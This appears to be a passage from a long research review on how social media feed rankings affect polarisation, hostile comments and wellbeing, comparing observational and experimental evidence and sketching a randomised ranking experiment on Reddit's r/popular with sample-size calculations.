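The larger experiment found a smaller change. The five rankings together lowered an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that change, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees on X, but the figure from X covers only warmth towards the other party. The comparison makes their result look better than it is, because some of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling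 less warm towards their own party.

The ranking that lowered toxic posts (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044) each had a significant effect, but the one that only raised constructive posts did not. The difference between the two Perspective-based rankings was not significant, so these results don't establish that lowering toxic posts explains the effect.

Comparisons of whole feeds have mostly found no effect on polarisation. Replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed in 2020 made no detectable difference to polarisation on Facebook or Instagram. On X in 2023, neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed affective polarisation, but switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Immediate reactions are easier to find. The 806 Twitter users said the algorithm's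 political tweets made them feel worse about the other side than the chronological ones did.

Feeds may change what people think of others' attitudes before they change people's own. On Bluesky, users of the engagement feed thought there was more animosity between the parties. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the two published accounts disagree about which way. A quotation in Northwestern University's release implies that users underestimated how much other people minded toxicity, while in Kellogg Insight's account they overestimated it. Kellogg Insight's account fits better with the release's own description of the result as unexpected. Brady suggests that users saw toxic posts draw angry replies and concluded that the community disapproved.

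### Anxiety and depression

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* found that using an extension to hide toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations after six weeks. On a standard 21-point anxiety questionnaire, the increase was 0.7 points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the harm doesn't seem to come from gaps in the feed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues think the filter cut people off from their social circle, since even rude posts from friends carry news about them. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, although the researchers began measuring it only after the first wave of the study had finished its main survey. The increase in symptoms was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where most conversation is between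 strangers.

The result needs replication. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, though the researchers found no sign that the treatment affected who dropped out. The proportion of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points, which is surprisingly large for a 0.15 shift in the average. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone's rose by that amount, no more than about 6% of people would cross any single cutoff. The much bigger experiment with five rankings found no effect on wellbeing. The results might differ because that experiment mostly moved or replaced posts rather than deleting them, or they might differ by chance.

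### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different treatments. Switching to a chronological feed changes far more than the amount of hostility. On X, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed, 27% more from political activists and 21% more from entertainment accounts. If hostile posts make people dislike the other party and some of the other changes have the opposite effect, the net effect could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only the hostile posts, and found an effect on polarisation. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking that added news also reduced polarisation without being designed to lower hostile posts.

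The effect of changing a feed can also depend on whether users start with the algorithm on or off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and that those who switched away from it kept the accounts they already followed. Turning an algorithm off may therefore not undo its earlier effects. This could explain why the 2020 study found no change in political attitudes. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of change in polarisation, because turning X's algorithm on didn't increase polarisation either.

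Researchers who doubt that feeds have much effect on attitudes have a good case. Besides the chronological feed, the collaboration with Meta tested fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources and no political advertisements, and found no effect on polarisation from any of them. The positive results are small. A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The outcome that changed was also one of ten main outcomes, and ten tests at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.5 false positives if there were no real effects. All five rankings changed the outcome in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they shared a control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five results together.

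Small effects make sense if most people rarely see the worst content and hardly ever respond to it. They also make null results from small experiments uninformative. A referee for the Bluesky study pointed out that the proposed design could detect effects down to about 0.10 standard deviations, whereas an earlier study with 17,635 participants had found effects on polarisation of 0.03 to 0.06. The proposed experiment would probably miss a real effect that small.

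The opposing argument is that experiments on individual users understate what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. The extensions worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues also expect people to post more constructively if constructive posts get more attention. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, similarly argues that under existing rankings, people who post learn what spreads and produce more of it, which gradually changes what everyone else can see. This effect is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it or rule it out, because they alter the feeds of a few thousand readers while the people who write the posts still face the old ranking.

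## How well observational methods match experiments, and what experiments miss

Matching and regression can miss a hidden confounder, but it is possible to measure how wrong they are in practice. A few research teams have estimated the same effect twice, once from a randomised experiment and once from records of ordinary activity. The gap between the two estimates shows the error in the observational one. The best of these comparisons cover advertisements and shared links rather than the rank of posts, but the problem is similar because people are more likely to see things that already interest them.

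### Facebook advertisements

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each one, Facebook withheld an advertisement from a random control group, which gave a trustworthy estimate of the "lift", the percentage by which seeing the advertisement raised the rate of some action, such as a purchase.

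The researchers then ignored the control group and, within the test group, compared people who saw the advertisement with people who could have seen it but didn't. This is the only comparison available after an ordinary campaign, and it is biased because Facebook's auction takes into account how likely each user is to respond.

The researchers tried to remove the bias by adjusting for more than 5,000 features, including Facebook's own predictions of each user's behaviour. One method was propensity-score matching with 100 strata, similar to the matching in the r/popular audit. The other, double machine learning, uses one model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict who acts, then estimates the effect from what the models leave unexplained.

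| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment by matching came closer to the truth than a raw comparison for more than 80% of the outcomes, but it removed at least half of the error for only about 40% of them. Double machine learning removed that much for more than half of the outcomes. Most errors were overestimates, but for purchases, double machine learning quite often estimated a negative effect where the experiment had found a positive one.

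The relative errors were worst where the true effect was small. For the early steps with a true lift of around 8%, matching typically gave an estimate of 91%. The r/popular audit's matched estimate is also 8%, but we can't shrink it by the same factor, because it is an estimate rather than a true effect and posts in a feed are not advertisements. However, the audit matched on eight features rather than 5,000, and its low E-value suggested that a modest confounder could explain the result.

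Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. The ad auction uses information available when it runs, and Facebook doesn't normally keep all of it for later analysis. The errors were smaller when few people would have acted without the ad, and when many people had not seen it and could serve as comparisons. A trending feed is a hard case under the first condition because its top posts would attract many comments even if they were ranked lower.

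An earlier study, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023; first published in 2019), found the same problem in 15 Facebook experiments. In half of them, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. The usual methods mostly overestimated the effect but sometimes significantly underestimated it, according to the publisher's summary, *How measurable is online advertising?* (INFORMS, 2019).

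### Records of past behaviour

In another comparison on Facebook, observational methods matched the experiment much better. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. In the experiment, Facebook randomly hid some friends' shares from users who would otherwise have seen them. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw the friend's share and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, a ratio of 6.8.

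For the observational version, the researchers replaced the control group with users who had not been exposed to a friend sharing the link. They then adjusted for different sets of characteristics:

| Characteristics included | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 |
| Demographics and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 |
| Demographics and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All of these, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |
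| *Experiment* | *6.8* |

With all the variables included, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Most of the improvement came from one variable, the number of links from the same website that the person had shared in the previous six months. For websites that few people had shared before, this variable contained little information, and all the estimates remained badly biased.

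The variable worked because it was closely related to the outcome and because the researchers measured it before the experiment began, so seeing the friend's story could not have changed it. The number of recent comments on an r/popular post is also closely related to the outcome, but the post's earlier rank affected it. Most posts on a trending feed are also only hours old, so they are more like the unfamiliar websites than the popular ones.

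A better variable for r/popular might be how quickly a post collected comments in its own community before it entered the top 100. Researchers could calculate this from the timestamps in a comment archive. This speed would still partly depend on the post's position on the community's page, but not on its position on r/popular. The success of the author's earlier posts might also help.

The two Facebook studies probably differ because what people saw was determined differently in each. A person's taste for a newspaper is fairly stable, so six months of sharing captures it well. Advertising auctions and "hot" rankings, by contrast, respond to new information. On Reddit's front pages, Moehring's ordinary regression gave a much higher estimate than the near-tie comparison for the top slot but a similar one for some lower slots, so the size of the error can vary even within one page.

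None of these comparisons used a proportion as the outcome. Whatever makes a thread busy raises the number of both undesired and other comments, so using the proportion that are undesired may cancel out much of the bias. This is a reason to trust the audit's result for that proportion somewhat more than its result for the number of undesired comments, but nobody has checked this reasoning against an experiment.

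### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Even an accurate count of clicks on a recommendation overstates the recommendation's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. That person may already have wanted a hat and would have searched for one without the recommendation.

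To estimate how often this happens, they used the browsing records of 2.1 million people over nine months. They looked for products whose page had a surge of visitors while direct traffic to a product recommended there stayed flat, which suggests that demand for the recommended product had not changed. Dividing the extra clicks on the recommendation by the extra visits gives the rate at which the recommendation itself causes clicks.

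They found more than 4,000 products with such surges and concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. About 30% of all product-page views came through recommendation links, so recommendations would have caused at most about 7.5% of all views. In a separate field trial with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%.

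The agreement is encouraging, but the two results are not closely comparable. The trial took place on another site, and the 75% applies to one type of recommendation and an unusual set of products. In a feed, likewise, a comment from someone who arrived through r/popular may not be an extra comment, because the same person might otherwise have found the post in their home feed later.

### When one post rises, another falls

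Randomisation removes selection bias but doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The median advertising experiment in *Close Enough?* had about 7.3 million users, yet only about 60% of the lifts in purchases and other final steps were distinguishable from zero.

An experiment can also precisely answer a narrower question than the one people care about. Suppose the heated post from the earlier example gets 10 comments at rank 2 and the calm post gets 4, and that moving either post to rank 1 multiplies its comments by 1.4. As before, 25% of replies to the heated post and 15% of replies to the calm post are undesired at any rank.

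| Order | Heated post | Calm post | All comments | Undesired comments | Undesired share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post first | 10 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 21.4% |
| Heated post first | 14 | 4 | 18 | 4.1 | 22.8% |

Moving the heated post to the top gets it 4 more comments, an increase of 40%. But the calm post loses 1.6, so the feed as a whole gains only 2.4, or 15%. If the two posts were equally appealing, the feed would gain nothing. It could even lose comments if readers spent time on the top post that they would otherwise have spent on several others.

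The last column shows that the feed's overall undesired share rises by 1.4 percentage points when the heated post goes first, because more of the discussion takes place under it. Rank doesn't change the undesired share within either post, so even a perfect position experiment would find no effect on either one. A null result for individual posts therefore doesn't mean that the order of the feed is harmless.

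A platform can't put every post at rank 1, so no experiment can measure the effect of doing so. It can instead compare two ranking rules. It could use one rule in some communities and the other rule in the rest, or switch between them every few hours. The problem with switching is that a thread that became hostile under one rule is still there when the next rule starts.

Randomising readers individually creates another kind of interference. If half the readers see a post at rank 1 and write more comments under it, the other half find a busier thread and perhaps a higher vote count. The treatment therefore also affects the control group.

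### Who takes part, and for how long

People in experiments are not a random sample of the site's users. Stray and colleagues recruited through market research firms and accepted only people who used the platforms on a desktop computer. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the researchers received 3,739 surveys in the final wave. They found no sign that dropping out depended on which ranking people had, so the comparison between rankings is probably fair.

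The results may still not apply to the people most responsible for abuse. People who keep a research extension running for months may be quite unlike those who follow a trending post into an unfamiliar community to start a fight. If a small group writes most of the hostile comments, a study can recruit thousands of ordinary users and include very few people from that group. Screenshot experiments are even further from ordinary use than experiments run through an extension.

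Short experiments also miss how people adapt to a change in ranking. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users adjust to changes on a platform over about three months, and suspect that their six-month study captured settled behaviour. This is plausible for how participants behave as readers, but not for how people write posts, because those writing them still faced the old ranking.

Changing the ranking for everyone might encourage calmer posts, but some users would learn which insults a classifier misses, or move their quarrels to a part of the site with different rules. An experiment would need to include whole communities for several months to show which response is most common.

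### Simulated users

Simulation may avoid these limits, because a researcher can change the feed for an entire artificial population. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) built such a population with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model OpenAI released in 2024. They gave each of 13,835 agents an age, gender and level of education, and showed each agent 20 feeds of 40 real posts from X. The agents could like, comment on or repost a post, or follow its author.

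The control feeds showed posts in random order. The agents engaged with 85% of the posts at the top but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower, and 70% of their actions went to the first three posts. When the researchers inserted two news posts at random places, agents engaged with news an average of 0.23 times per feed. Moving the two posts to first and third place raised this to 1.62.

Position does affect what people choose, but the effect seems to be much less steep. In the screenshot experiment with r/popular posts, people chose the tenth post about two-thirds as often as the first. The decline would probably be sharper in a real feed, but it is still hard to believe that people would show a gap as large as the one between 85% and 0.7%.

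Li and colleagues give a likely reason. A person scrolls through a feed, whereas an agent receives all of it as one block of text, and language models are known to treat the beginning of a long text differently from the rest. Because the order was random, position must have caused the difference, but the effect may reflect how a model processes text more than how people read a feed.

The simulation did better on the effect of how much news the feed contains. Each percentage point the researchers added to the share of news in the feed raised the share of news in the agents' activity by 1.1 to 1.3 points, compared with 1.36 points in an experiment with human YouTube users. No comparable human study exists for moving news up the feed, so the researchers could not test the simulated effect of position in the same way, and they advise caution about its size.

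Simulated users would probably be even less reliable for studying undesired comments. Developers train chat models to be civil, so any abuse from an agent would depend heavily on its instructions. Simulations can help researchers choose which rankings to test on people, as Li and colleagues propose.

### An experiment on the undesired share

The missing experiment would randomise the rank of real posts on a live trending feed and measure the replies. It might work as follows:

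1. At each update, the platform finds pairs of posts with nearly equal scores and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. Everyone sees the same order for the next ten minutes.
2. The platform logs who saw each post, at what rank, and whether they already belonged to its community.
3. It saves every comment the moment somebody posts it, before moderators can remove it.
4. Raters judge the comments without knowing the post's rank. A classifier can do most of the work if human raters check that its errors are equally common at high and low ranks.
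5. The researchers compare the number of undesired comments and the undesired share at the two ranks. They also add up the undesired comments for each pair of posts, because abuse that only moves from one post to its neighbour adds nothing overall.

If everyone sees the same order, a post's whole audience changes with its rank, as it does in reality. The logs would let researchers separate newcomers' comments from those of existing members.

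### How many comments it would need

In the r/popular audit, Chan and colleagues found a median undesired share of 19%. Suppose the aim is to detect a rise to 20%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that four out of five such studies would detect the rise if it were real, using a 5% significance level. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two shares. Then:

comments per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

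The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With shares of 0.19 and 0.20:

comments per arm = 7.85 × (0.1539 + 0.1600) / 0.0001 ≈ 24,600

This assumes that every comment is independent, but comments on the same post resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures how much, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for complete uniformity within each post. For posts with m comments each, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

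1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

A typical r/popular post gains 12 comments in ten minutes. If the correlation is 0.05, which is a guess, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, and each arm needs about 38,000 comments from some 3,200 posts. A rough calculation from the variation in undesired shares among the audit's posts gives a correlation nearer 0.08, which would raise the requirement to about 46,000 comments per arm.

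Reddit has enough posts for such a study. The audit recorded around 420 new posts a day in the top 100. If nearly all of them had a close rival to swap with, a study that used each post once could find the 6,400 it needs in a little over two weeks. Running it for longer would still be wise, so that a single election or scandal didn't dominate the results.

Classification errors would increase the sample size needed. With the error rates from the earlier example (70% of undesired comments caught, 5% of the others wrongly flagged), the measured gap shrinks to 0.65 points, and the required sample more than doubles, to about 54,000 comments per arm before allowing for clustering.

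The required sample depends far more on the size of the effect. If the rise is half a point instead of one, the sample must be roughly four times as large, about 150,000 comments per arm with a correlation of 0.05. The audit's regressions suggest a difference of only about one point across the whole top 100. If rank causes that difference and each position contributes equally, swapping two neighbours in the ranking would change the share by about a hundredth of a point. Detecting that change would take about 240 million comments per arm, even without clustering.

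Swapping neighbouring posts could therefore reveal a sudden jump in hostility, perhaps at rank 1, but not a gradual change across ranks. The researchers could create larger differences in rank by shuffling groups of ten or twenty posts with similar scores. They could also keep some randomly chosen posts off r/popular for an hour, much as Facebook hid some friends' links. That would test most directly whether the arrival of outsiders worsens behaviour, although people whose posts were withheld could reasonably object.

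A null result would also be useful. With 38,000 comments per arm, the 95% interval would extend about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate, so if the two shares came out equal, the study could rule out a rise of one point but not half a point.

### Who could run it

Reddit is the obvious candidate because it controls the order of r/popular and can record who sees each post and what they do next. The comparisons on Facebook were possible because each research team included people who worked there. But a company may hesitate to publish evidence that its feed increases abuse, so an outside team would want a public plan and a guaranteed right to publish the findings, both agreed before the results were in.

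Outsiders can't change r/popular, and observing it is becoming harder. Li and colleagues note that platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to their data interfaces. Reddit's remaining public access is due to end in March 2027. Even through the old interface, researchers could get only posts, votes and comments, with no record of who had seen a post, so a complete archive could not replace the logs in the second step.

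A browser extension can reorder Reddit for volunteers without the company's help. The experiment described above needs about 76,000 comments across its two arms. That is equivalent to only about 6% of the posts and comments that Stray and colleagues collected, but all 76,000 would have to appear under posts whose rank the researchers had randomised.

The bigger problem is that an extension leaves most of a post's audience unchanged. It could show whether the same person writes differently under a post at rank 1, but not whether reaching rank 1 attracts a more hostile audience. Running such an experiment also takes a lot of work. In April 2026, Ceren Budak, one of Stray's colleagues on the project, gave a lecture on what it had required, including engineering the content filters and coordinating several institutions.

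Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from very large platforms to study risks to society. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and cover only services that the European Commission has designated, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reddit was not among them then. Researchers could ask a designated platform such as X for its logs of who saw what, and perhaps for the results of its own past tests, but the law does not let them order a platform to swap posts.

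Smaller versions of the experiment don't need that permission. Reddit's moderators can pin a post to the top of their own community, and could choose at random which of two posts to pin. However, a pin also visibly endorses the post, and mostly members see it. On Bluesky, outsiders can run their own feeds, so a research team could randomise the order of posts for each subscriber and log each view. The main difficulty would be attracting enough subscribers who write comments, including some who write bad ones.
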